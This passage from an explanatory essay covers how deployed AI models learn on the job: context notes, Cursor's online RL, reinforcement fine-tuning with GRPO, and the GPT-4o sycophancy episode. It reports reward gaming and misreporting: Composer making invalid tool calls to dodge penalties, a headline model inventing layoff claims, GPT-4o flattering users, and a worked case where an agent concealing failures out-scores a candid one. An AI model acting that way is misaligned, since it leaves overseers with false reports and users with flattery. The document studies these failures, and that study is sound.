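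For the building firm, one entry might be "Check this supplier's invoice numbers before paying, because he tends to bill twice." Each entry has counts of how often it has helped or done harm, and the software removes near-duplicates. The method beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. It could often learn from the results of its own actions, such as a program that failed to run, without anyone giving it the answers. A later system, described in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also revises its own method of writing the notes. Its notes were between 1,500 and 86,000 tokens long, depending on the task.

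### Lost reasons, taste and sharing

Patel's complaint that summaries drop the reasons for decisions is the easiest to answer. Belcak and colleagues agree that summaries lose information, giving the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report one of them. Their solution is to keep the full record outside the context window and let the agent search it. That works for coin tosses because the agent knows what to look for, but when Claude Code undid Patel's optimization, it probably didn't know there was an explanation to search for. A longer window would have kept the explanation in context. A standing instruction to search the history before undoing earlier work would need less compute and might do nearly as well.

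Patel also doubts that notes can teach a skill, as in his story about saxophone students. The gains in SkillsBench show that written instructions can teach a good deal of it, at least for work with clear procedures. Taste is harder to write down. A longer context would help by keeping examples, including every clip Patel rejected and what he said about it, so nobody would have to describe his taste. But the model would still have to infer his taste from those examples, and the models that Yen and colleagues tested were often poor at that with long inputs. A longer context won't remove Patel's objection unless models also get better at learning patterns from examples.

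Patel's remaining objection is that what a model learns from one user doesn't help the others. He argued in a piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more people, and that human learning compresses experience into intuitions instead of storing all of it. A longer window doesn't solve this, because six months of records from a million small firms would come to 3.75 trillion tokens, and most owners wouldn't want other firms to see theirs. Much of this knowledge matters only to one firm, but a better way to detect duplicate invoices would be useful to all of them.

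Users can share general lessons of this kind as written skills, and Li and colleagues counted about two million in public collections, but agents can struggle to find the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes tests in which agents often failed to load a suitable skill even when it was directly available. They did worse when irrelevant skills were beside it, and worse still when they had to search a collection of 34,000. If the collection had no skill made for the task, the agents did little better than with no skills.

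One advantage of written records over lessons in the weights is that a firm can give them to any model. A new model can't use the old one's cache, because the cached numbers depend on the old model's weights, but it can read the original text, in batches if necessary. At Fable 5's price for new text, reading the bookkeeper's 3.75 million tokens once would cost $37.50.

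## Cursor: a model updated from its users' behavior

The company behind the code editor Cursor has updated the weights of two of its models several times a day based on what programmers do with the models' output, whereas written records leave a model's weights unchanged. It developed both training systems before SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

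### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the next edit is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

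GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this in 2022. The filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained the Tab model to make this judgment itself. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

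0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing nothing earns 0, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. For any other threshold t, Cursor could use rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The model isn't given p and has to learn to estimate it from the code. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

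The training relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the model's average reward, s is the state of the user's code, and a is the model's action, which may be to do nothing. R is the reward that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to that action. The formula shows how to change the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The average has to be over the current model's actions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

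The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. Fewer unwanted suggestions make the editor less distracting, but they are better evidence that the model learned when to show nothing than that it learned to write better code.

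A missing keypress is also a crude sign of rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. The imitation counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user only stopped to answer the phone. Such errors matter little across millions of requests, but they could mislead a model that learned from an afternoon of one person's work.

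### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's agent model, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar method for training it on real use:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
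3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about something the model produced. He declined to describe the reward in more detail.

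One of the tests is CursorBench, a private set of engineering tasks. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor says most of these tasks come from the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Public tests are less reliable because agents look up the answers, so Cursor now limits which websites an agent can reach during those tests.

Charlie O'Neill, the head of model training at the AI company Baseten, said on a podcast with Patel that Cursor discards any version that doesn't improve on its internal benchmark, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's Chinese report on the podcast. That rule is stricter than the one Jackson and colleagues describe, since they mention only a check for significant losses. The difference could matter because a five-hour cycle allows more than 140 releases a month, and losses too small to notice in one release could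 add up.

Cursor measured the gains on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With the new training, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

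Most of Composer's ability still comes from training before release. Cursor describes Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as a substantial improvement on Composer 2, and credits more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that learning from users is currently inefficient. In a simulated environment, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A real user makes a request only once, so if the result is bad, it is hard to tell whether the model did poorly or the request was unusually difficult. Patel's point about work that nobody can replay therefore applies even to programming once a real user is involved. Cursor compensates for this by using very large batches of data, and many of its chips sit idle while it waits for responses.

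Users also won't keep using a bad model long enough for it to learn from them. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks helped train Composer, therefore called learning from users "the cherry on top". The main advantage of learning from users is that they are real. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing the work, and Cassano says models sometimes recognize a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

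### Avoiding a bad score by doing nothing

Tab's reward is designed to be zero when the model shows no suggestion. Composer's reward had two similar ways to avoid a penalty, neither of which Cursor had intended, and the model learned to use both.

In one case, Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call, and it learned to do so on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earned 1 and failure −1, for example, an invalid call would be the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

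In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward. A bookkeeping model scored only on the entries it posts could learn the same habit and ask the owner about every difficult invoice instead of posting an entry.

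Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that gaming is a bigger risk when a model trains on real use, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores the data. But they argue that gaming is also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, so each attempt alerts the company to a flaw.

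This is reasonable for failures that users notice quickly. But Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, points out in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* that programmers tend to accept whatever an agent does, and discover several changes later that it broke everything. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a fault takes a week to appear, Cursor may have released more than thirty versions by then. Users may also reward a model for flattery, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

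Feedback will arrive more slowly as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in once every few hours or less often, though the users' judgments should be clearer because they will be evaluating finished work. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen the update cycle again. In bookkeeping, some of the most useful feedback comes when the accountant reviews the year's books, by which time the model may have made the same mistake every month.

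### The same lessons for everyone

Cursor has shown that a company can keep improving a released model by training it on real use, a form of on-the-job learning in which the weights change repeatedly. But all users get the same improvements. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel objects that Cursor's Tab model learns only which edits people accept, and does so from hundreds of millions of requests a day. He had not seen any model learn different things for different users in this way. He attributes this to poor sample efficiency, since one user's session provides too little data.

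Cursor's Tab model receives 400 million requests a day, or about 25 million in an hour and a half. If the bookkeeper makes 50 decisions a day that someone could approve or reject, she would need 2,000 years to produce as many. Cursor may not need nearly that much data, and a correction from the building firm's owner is far more informative than a keypress. Even so, one small firm's approvals would not be enough to produce a new model the same day with Cursor's method.

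Composer becomes specialized in Cursor's product rather than in any one customer's work. Cassano says the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor and wants to devote all of the model's capacity to it. The model learns how Cursor's tools behave, which is useful to every customer. Training does not encourage it to store facts that matter to only one customer, such as a rule that the customer's billing code must never round down.

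Patel's criticism overlooks a way shared training could help with local knowledge. Cursor trains Tab on feedback from a wide variety of projects, each with its own naming habits and conventions. A model that picks up those habits from the surrounding code should have more of its suggestions accepted. Shared feedback could therefore make a model better at adapting to each employer within its context window, although it would store nothing about any of them. Cursor's published results can't show whether this happened, because they report only averages over all users.

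What the model learns from users may also be lost when Cursor replaces it. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Robinson says the company wants to train its next model from scratch. That model would start without the changes that users' behavior had made to the old one's weights. Cursor can carry over some of the lessons, because it also sorts users' complaints into types of weakness and builds tests and training tasks around them. Real use therefore helps Cursor decide which environments to build.

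People at Cursor have wanted to go further. Ashvin Nair, who works on Cursor's models, said in a late 2025 conversation, Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning*, that he hoped for models that encounter a bug or a user's habit once and keep it in their weights forever. He described this as the next big shift in the field. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, whose code differs from the average.

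### Separate models for separate customers

Trajectory sells a service that retrains models for individual companies. WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes its work for Decagon, which makes customer-support agents. Trajectory starts with an open model adapted to Decagon's product and records cases where the model falls short, such as when a shopper trying to return something is passed to a human. It trains a new version on these cases as often as once a week. Trajectory says its models beat those of the leading developers on the narrow tasks that matter most to its customers.

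This is closer to what Patel wants, since Decagon's model learns different things from the models of Trajectory's other customers, such as the legal AI company Harvey. But Decagon sells software to many businesses, and a model trained on all of their support conversations may learn how to handle returns in general without learning the exception that one shop makes for its regulars. Karanam expects training for each organization, and perhaps for each of its customers, but described it as still to come.

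He also explained how he would decide whether a lesson belongs in the model's shared weights or in its context. If a tool keeps failing when agents call it in a certain way, the correction should go into the weights because it benefits every user. A user's request never to use a particular feature should stay in the context, as should a fact such as a company's removal from the stock exchange. By this reasoning, much of what the bookkeeper knows about the building firm would never enter a model's weights, and the firm would lose little by keeping it in notes.

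Engram, a start-up founded in 2025, wants to put much more into the weights. Its co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin told Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train a separate model for each team on its documents, conversations with agents and feedback, usually by adding a small set of extra weights to an existing model. Engram's partners include Microsoft, Harvey and Notion, which makes software for shared documents. Lin argues that one shared model can't learn everything customers want to teach it, because some of it is private and some conflicts. For example, one building firm may correctly treat van repairs as a general expense, while another correctly charges them to whichever job the van was on.

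Learning from documents also helps when feedback is scarce, since a team that has rated very few answers may still have years of files. Biderman says that a trained model can answer some questions about a team's people and priorities in 100 tokens, while the best general models would use 100,000 to search and read. He concedes that constantly changing facts are hard to train into weights. According to AI Engineer's *Engram*, Engram's research with Harvey therefore combines trained weights with structured notes and document search.

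O'Neill says that hundreds of small updates for a single company lead to catastrophic forgetting. Privacy is another obstacle, because many software companies have promised not to train on their customers' data. Karanam suggests generating artificial examples that resemble the data, but these may leave out the oddities that make one employer different from the next.

Engram or Trajectory could answer Patel's criticism directly by swapping models between two customers in the same line of business. If each model did clearly better at the firm where it had trained, and its advantage grew over several months of work, the test would show that a model can learn a particular workplace. If both models did equally well at either firm, the company would have built a smaller version of what Cursor already has.

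## Reinforcement fine-tuning on one firm's work

A firm can build a training environment from its own past work and run RL in it, instead of waiting for a model that learns like an employee. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a service for this called reinforcement fine-tuning. McKay reports in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning* that the company later let verified organizations use it to train the o4-mini model.

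OpenAI is closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers can't start training jobs after January 6, 2027. The service supports only o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026, before that deadline.

Other companies still offer the method, mostly for models whose weights anyone can download. In February, AWS announced support for Qwen and OpenAI's open models (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its own o4-mini service in April. In November, Anthony's *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (2026) described OpenRL, Google software that runs the training on a company's own computer cluster.

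### From old invoices to a trained model

Suppose the building firm's owner wants a model to enter suppliers' invoices. He first has to check that the task has right answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* suggests asking whether experts working separately, with the same information as the model, reach the same answer. Experts who could see the firm's rule would agree on how to categorize a van repair, but they might disagree on how hard to press a customer who pays late.

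The owner then collects cases. Each one contains what the bookkeeper could see on the day, such as the invoice and the ledger up to that date, and the entry the accountant finally approved. OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred cases. The owner should keep some out of training to test the model, ideally those from the most recent months, because he wants to know how it will handle next month's invoices.

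Next, someone writes the verifier, which OpenAI calls a grader. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about an invented company's security. A program checks whether the verdict is right, a second model rates the explanation, and each counts for half the score. For the invoices, the verifier could give half a point for the right account and half for correctly reporting whether the firm has already paid the bill.

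During training, the model attempts each case several times. Many firms use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek published in 2024, or one of its successors. GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same case:

relative advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes four attempts at an invoice that the supplier has sent twice.

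| Attempt | Account | Duplicate | Score | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | caught | 1 | +1.41 |
| 2 | right | missed | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | caught | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | missed | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is

√[(0.5² + 0² + 0² + (−0.5)²) / 4] = √0.125 ≈ 0.354

The first attempt scored 0.5 above the mean, and 0.5 / 0.354 is about 1.41. Training changes the weights to make the first attempt more likely and the fourth less likely. The second and third have no effect, even though each got something right that the other got wrong.

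Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Kyle Corbitt, who founded the training company OpenPipe and now works at its buyer, CoreWeave, explains why this still works. Training makes the largest changes to tokens that the model was unlikely to produce. If an attempt did unusually well, an unusual choice was probably the reason, such as looking up earlier payments. Irrelevant unusual words get credit too, but over many cases they should matter less than choices that repeatedly help.

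If all four attempts score the same, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that case, whether it was always right, always wrong or always half right. With a pass-or-fail verifier, a model that passes with probability p gets the same result on all n attempts with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

With four attempts per case, a model that passes half the time would waste 12.5% of cases, and one that passes 5% of the time would waste 81%. Sixteen attempts would reduce that 81% to 44%. This is why OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends tasks the model can already do occasionally, and scores that rise gradually as answers improve.

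A firm can also choose training cases to suit the model. *Wnuan* (2026), which describes a model trained to answer questions about one company's private knowledge, compared three ways of selecting training questions. Concentrating on questions the model still got wrong produced the highest validation score. But Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, a controlled comparison on public data, found that room for improvement is not enough on its own for reinforcement learning to help.

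After some training, the firm tests the model on the cases it kept back and reads some of the answers. Corbitt's customers usually go through three to eight short runs, correcting the verifier after each. In one of his early experiments, he trained a model to write headlines for the website Hacker News and scored them with a second model that predicted how many votes a story would get. The first model learned to ignore the stories and claim in every headline that Google was laying off 75% of its workforce. Corbitt added a judge that gave a headline zero if the story did not support it, and the problem went away. He finds such reward gaming easy to catch on narrow tasks, because a model that discovers a trick uses it everywhere.

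The firm has to repeat at least part of this process when the work changes. If the accountant starts putting van repairs under a different account, the old cases will train the model to make mistakes unless each case includes the rule that applied at the time.

### What one company gained

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) give one of the fullest accounts of such a project in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. Their company, T-Tech, trained an agent to answer customers' questions about a referral program that pays bonuses for inviting friends. They started with the open model Qwen3.6-27B and trained it with GRPO on 4,270 past support conversations.

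Training the agent to imitate the human operators' replies would teach it to state facts it could not know, because the operators knew things that the agent had no way to look up. A checking agent called Walker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and could fully confirm only 74.8% of them from the company's documents and customer records. About half of the unconfirmed claims depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete.

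Editors and developers used Walker's findings to write down missing rules and extend the agent's access to data. The agent's documents grew from about 34,000 to 47,000 tokens. Training then used a score whose main part was

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p is the share of the agent's claims supported by the evidence it had looked up, and c is roughly the share of the operator's confirmed claims that its answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers none of the operator's claims earns 0.3. One that covers them all, but with only half of its own claims supported, earns 0.5. The full score also rewarded looking things up and penalized breaking the company's rules, including errors that professional reviewers had found in 674 of the agent's answers.

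Over eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned about 17,500 conversations to the agent and about 17,500 to its existing bot, which followed a fixed procedure. The agent handled 80.8% of its conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the bot. A conversation can end without solving the customer's problem, but fewer of the agent's customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, compared with 34.1% for the bot). T-Tech ran the test itself, and its reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the conversation segments they checked.

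Random assignment makes the gain credible, but the comparison measures the combined effect of the training and the new documents and tools. The company put most of the facts in documents, and training taught the agent to look them up and stick to them, so the gain doesn't show that the weights now hold what an experienced operator knows.

The project also showed that a plausible score can mislead. T-Tech trained another version to answer as the operators did, and a judge model calibrated on human ratings rated it better in 74.2% of decided comparisons. With real customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the version T-Tech chose.

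Other companies give less detail. According to VentureBeat, Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, trained an open model with RL on whether Fin had really resolved customers' problems. Intercom reports in *Announcing Fin Apex* that one large gaming customer's resolution rate then rose from 68% to 75%. The company measured this itself and chose which customer to mention, so a typical customer may have gained less.

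A firm can also overestimate the gain from training if it measures that gain with the verifier it trained on. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), training raised a model's score from 8.457 to 9.514, above Claude Opus 4.6's 9.365. The researchers warn that the same judge was used in training, and they rely more on a separate analysis that did not use it.

### When prompting does as well

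T-Tech also tried GPT-5.5, without further training, on real customers for nine days. It closed 85.2% of conversations without an operator, slightly more than the trained agent's 84.4%. T-Tech still preferred its own model because it wanted to control running costs and avoid depending on another company's service.

GPT-5.5 may have made more mistakes than the trained agent. On test conversations that the old bot had failed to handle, a judge found unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules in 17.5% of GPT-5.5's answers and 8.6% of the trained agent's. But GPT-5.5 addressed what the customer wanted 86.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the trained agent. Stoianov and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.5 made critical errors with real customers, which would be the fairest comparison.

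Better instructions helped the small model much less. When software searched for a better prompt for Qwen3.6-27B, the share of flagged answers fell only from 68.6% to 58.6%. So the choice is often between a strong model with good instructions and a cheaper one with training. *Learning to Present* (2026) used GRPO to teach a small model to make slides. The trained model easily beat its untrained version but reached only 91.2% of Claude Opus's quality.

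The Brazilian bank Nubank improved its card-support agent without training a model. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank used simulated customers to compare models, reasoning settings and prompts for the agent. This setup was close to a training environment, but Nubank used it only to choose among those options. In a live test, the winning model raised the share of customers who solved their problem without staff by 8.82 percentage points.

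Training is more useful when a strong model can't learn enough from documents, or takes too long to respond. C3 AI, a business-software company, has its own system for describing data, which doesn't appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models that could look up C3's documentation passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents with more tools passed about 60%, but took roughly two minutes to respond. C3 therefore trains its own model for this work.

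Corbitt tells firms to keep using a leading model if it does the job reasonably well. Training slows down every later change, so he recommends it mainly for products that must answer quickly, such as phone agents and dictation software. His trained models typically respond in about 30% of the time a leading model takes. His advice is fairly credible because he earns his living from training and would gain by recommending it more widely. It also suggests that most of his customers come to him for reasons other than a leading model's lack of context about their company.

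### When a better base model arrives

A human employee keeps what she has learned when her employer buys new software, but a firm that moves to a better base model has to train again, because the changes it made to the old model's weights generally won't work in the new one. If the firm stays with its trained model, a newer one may soon outperform it, as the rise in Epoch's scores within a month suggests.

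The firm can keep its cases and its verifier, though. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells tools for this kind of training, says in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that a firm can use the same environment to compare models, improve prompts or train weights. When a new model comes out, the building firm could test it on last year's invoices and find out in an afternoon whether the model still needs training. Lorica reports that C3 has repeated its training on five generations of base models.

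Computing is often the cheapest part of such a project. Corbitt's runs cost between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a larger project, where one training stage took 57 hours on 32 H100 chips. At the rental price Belcak and colleagues give, that would cost about $7,000. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for the final training run of its legal model, but its technology chief estimates that the two-year effort cost about $40 million, including people and infrastructure. The model handles only 5 to 10% of the AI work in the company's legal assistant, mostly reviewing large sets of documents.

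Whether a firm can keep its trained model depends on where it trained the model. OpenAI will run a customer's fine-tuned model only until it retires the base model. In the customer discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asks whether the money spent on training would then be wasted. Much of it would be, unless the customer had kept the cases and verifier. A firm that trains an open model can keep the weights and run them indefinitely, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises custom models "you own". But the model will be worth less each year if better ones keep appearing.

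If the rules were stored in the model's weights, frequent rule changes would make retraining expensive. Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, instead includes the current procedures in its customer-service model's input. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE* that each training example includes the procedures that applied at the time, so the model learns to follow whichever version it is given. A revised refund policy can then take effect without retraining the model. The building firm could handle its rule about van repairs in the same way.

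### Can agents build the training loops?

Customer support suits reinforcement fine-tuning because it produces thousands of similar conversations, each with a written record and some sign of how it went. Most of the building firm's work doesn't produce data like this. Invoices might, since 200 a month would give the firm 2,400 cases a year, which is plenty. But only a dozen of those might come from the supplier who bills twice. The bookkeeper closes the books only once a year, and nobody can score her phone calls reliably. The firm has the fewest cases for the kind of local knowledge that Patel says a model has to learn on the job.

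Patel also objects that nobody will build a separate training loop for each small task, such as recognizing macrophages on one laboratory's slides. Corbitt's experience supports this, because he has trouble hiring people who can build good environments. They have to anticipate every shortcut a model might learn, and they may not discover a mistake until after training. One loop can cover several tasks, which helps a little. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, found that models trained on several kinds of search generalized much better than models trained on one. But someone still has to supply the cases and scoring for each kind.

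Agents could do much of this work. Walker already did some of it at T-Tech by checking thousands of operators' claims and finding gaps in the documents. Keeta has automated more of it. There, a leading model from another developer inspects the agent's conversations around the clock and determines whether a failure came from the agent or from something else, such as a faulty tool. It also finds the first wrong decision and writes a correction. Training then uses self-distillation instead of scores. Software also turns the current procedures into a new test for each candidate model. Engineers fix the faulty tools, and a person approves each release.

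Over five updates, the share of cases that inspection confirmed as bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace. Keeta made these measurements itself. Accuracy in simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it. Completely replacing GPT-5.4 cuts the cost of serving each order by 70.5%.

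Cheaper loops would make much smaller tasks worth training for. If better invoice entry saved the building firm ten five-minute corrections a month, it would be worth $20 a month at the bookkeeper's rate of $24 an hour. If an engineer spent two days on the loop at $100 an hour, the firm would need 80 months to recover the $1,600, and the base model would be obsolete long before then. If an agent could do the same work for $100, the firm would break even in five months.

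An agent that could notice a weakness, collect the cases, ask the owner about the doubtful ones, and train and test a new version overnight would be learning on the job, and the owner wouldn't care that the process involved an environment. Patel's objection to the labor of building loops would then be much weaker, though a model would still need more examples than a person does.

Keeta's system also depends on a separate model to judge the one in training. Jiang and colleagues chose this design because a model that diagnoses its own failures may reinforce its mistakes. It makes sense for replacing an expensive model with a cheap one, but it is unclear what could judge the strongest model available. That model might still learn from hindsight, since a customer's complaint or the accountant's correction can reveal a mistake that was hard to see at the time. But Epoch found that models tend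 to favor their own output, so the owner may have to keep checking work that calls for judgment.

An agent could collect a few hundred images of doubtful dots, ask the biologist to label them, and train a model on her answers. The afternoon of labeling is worthwhile if she expects to look at such slides for years, but if the project has only those few hundred dots, she will have finished the job herself before training starts.

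## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a reward

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, but chatbot users give their opinions for free. In April 2025, OpenAI used more of those opinions to train GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them instead of being honest. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

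OpenAI's RL combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often helpful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

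Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs are worth 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Flattery earns a higher combined reward than honesty once w is above one third, although the main reward still favors honesty. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the real weights or reports results for a version trained without the new reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

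The update passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI relied on the user trial and released the update. But it had judged the model in that trial by ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which is much the same evidence that the new reward used, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in the trial.

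OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday, the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

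### Five signals from real work

An agent's office work leaves more evidence than a chat does, including edits, finished accounts and whether customers return. The table compares five signals that a developer could turn into a deployment reward.

| Signal | Delay | Noise | Who can influence it | How an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rating | Seconds to minutes | High, since moods and tastes vary | Any user, including a malicious one | Flatter the user or hide a failure |
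| Accepted edit | Seconds to hours | Moderate, since people accept work they haven't read | The user and the designer of the software | Make only safe edits, or ones that look right |
| Supervisor's review | Hours to weeks | Lower, if the supervisor checks the evidence | The supervisor, and the agent through its reports | Write a polished report that leaves out the problem |
| Business result | Weeks to years | High, since many other things affect it | Customers, competitors and other staff | Pick easy cases, or gain now at the cost of later |
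| Self-assessment | None | Low, but with consistent errors | The model | Give itself high marks |

The signals that are hardest to fake tend to arrive last. The building firm could reward an agent for the share of customers who pay within 30 days, which the agent couldn't raise through flattery. But it could threaten customers into paying, and the firm wouldn't find out until a year later, when those customers hired another builder.

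Outsiders can also affect the signal without meaning to train the agent. If suppliers' complaints count against the agent, a supplier who bills twice will influence its training, because he will complain whenever it refuses to pay the second bill.

A model's own judgment is immediate and free, but it can go badly wrong. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-2B score each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the score as the reward. Even before training, when asked to grade itself, the model gave a 9 in 42 of its 71 clear answers. The 60 training runs had very different results. Some models began to claim feelings, and one learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. This was a toy project with a tiny model, and a strong model would judge its work better, but Epoch found that leading models are also biased toward their own output.

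Noise makes any of these signals slow to use at a small firm. Suppose the owner wants to know whether one agent gets 85% of invoices right and another 80%. Even if he could recognize every mistake, he would need about 900 invoices from each agent to detect the difference reliably, by a standard calculation. If the firm handles 200 invoices a month, collecting all 1,800 would take nine months.

### When hiding failures wins

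More data reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the signal favors the wrong behavior. Suppose the first agent is candid. It gets 85% of the invoices right and admits to the rest, so the owner approves 85% of its work. The second agent gets 80% right and presents its failures as successes. The owner notices half of them, so he approves

80% + ½ × 20% = 90%

Of 1,000 invoices, the candid agent leaves 150 that need fixing, and the owner knows about all of them. The concealing agent leaves 200, and 100 of those stay in the books because the owner doesn't know about them. A reward based on approval would still favor the concealing agent, and collecting ten times as many approvals would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

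More generally, if an agent succeeds with probability s and a share h of its failures goes unnoticed, its approval rate is

s + (1 − s)h

With s at 80%, the concealing agent scores higher than the candid one whenever h is above 25%. Once a task has failed, admitting it earns nothing, while hiding it earns half a point on average, so RL makes hiding more likely even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

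The owner could have an accountant audit a random share q of the approved work and subtract k points for each hidden failure. If an approval is worth 1 point and the accountant recognizes every mistake, the concealing agent's average reward becomes

0.80 + 0.10 × [1 − q(1 + k)]

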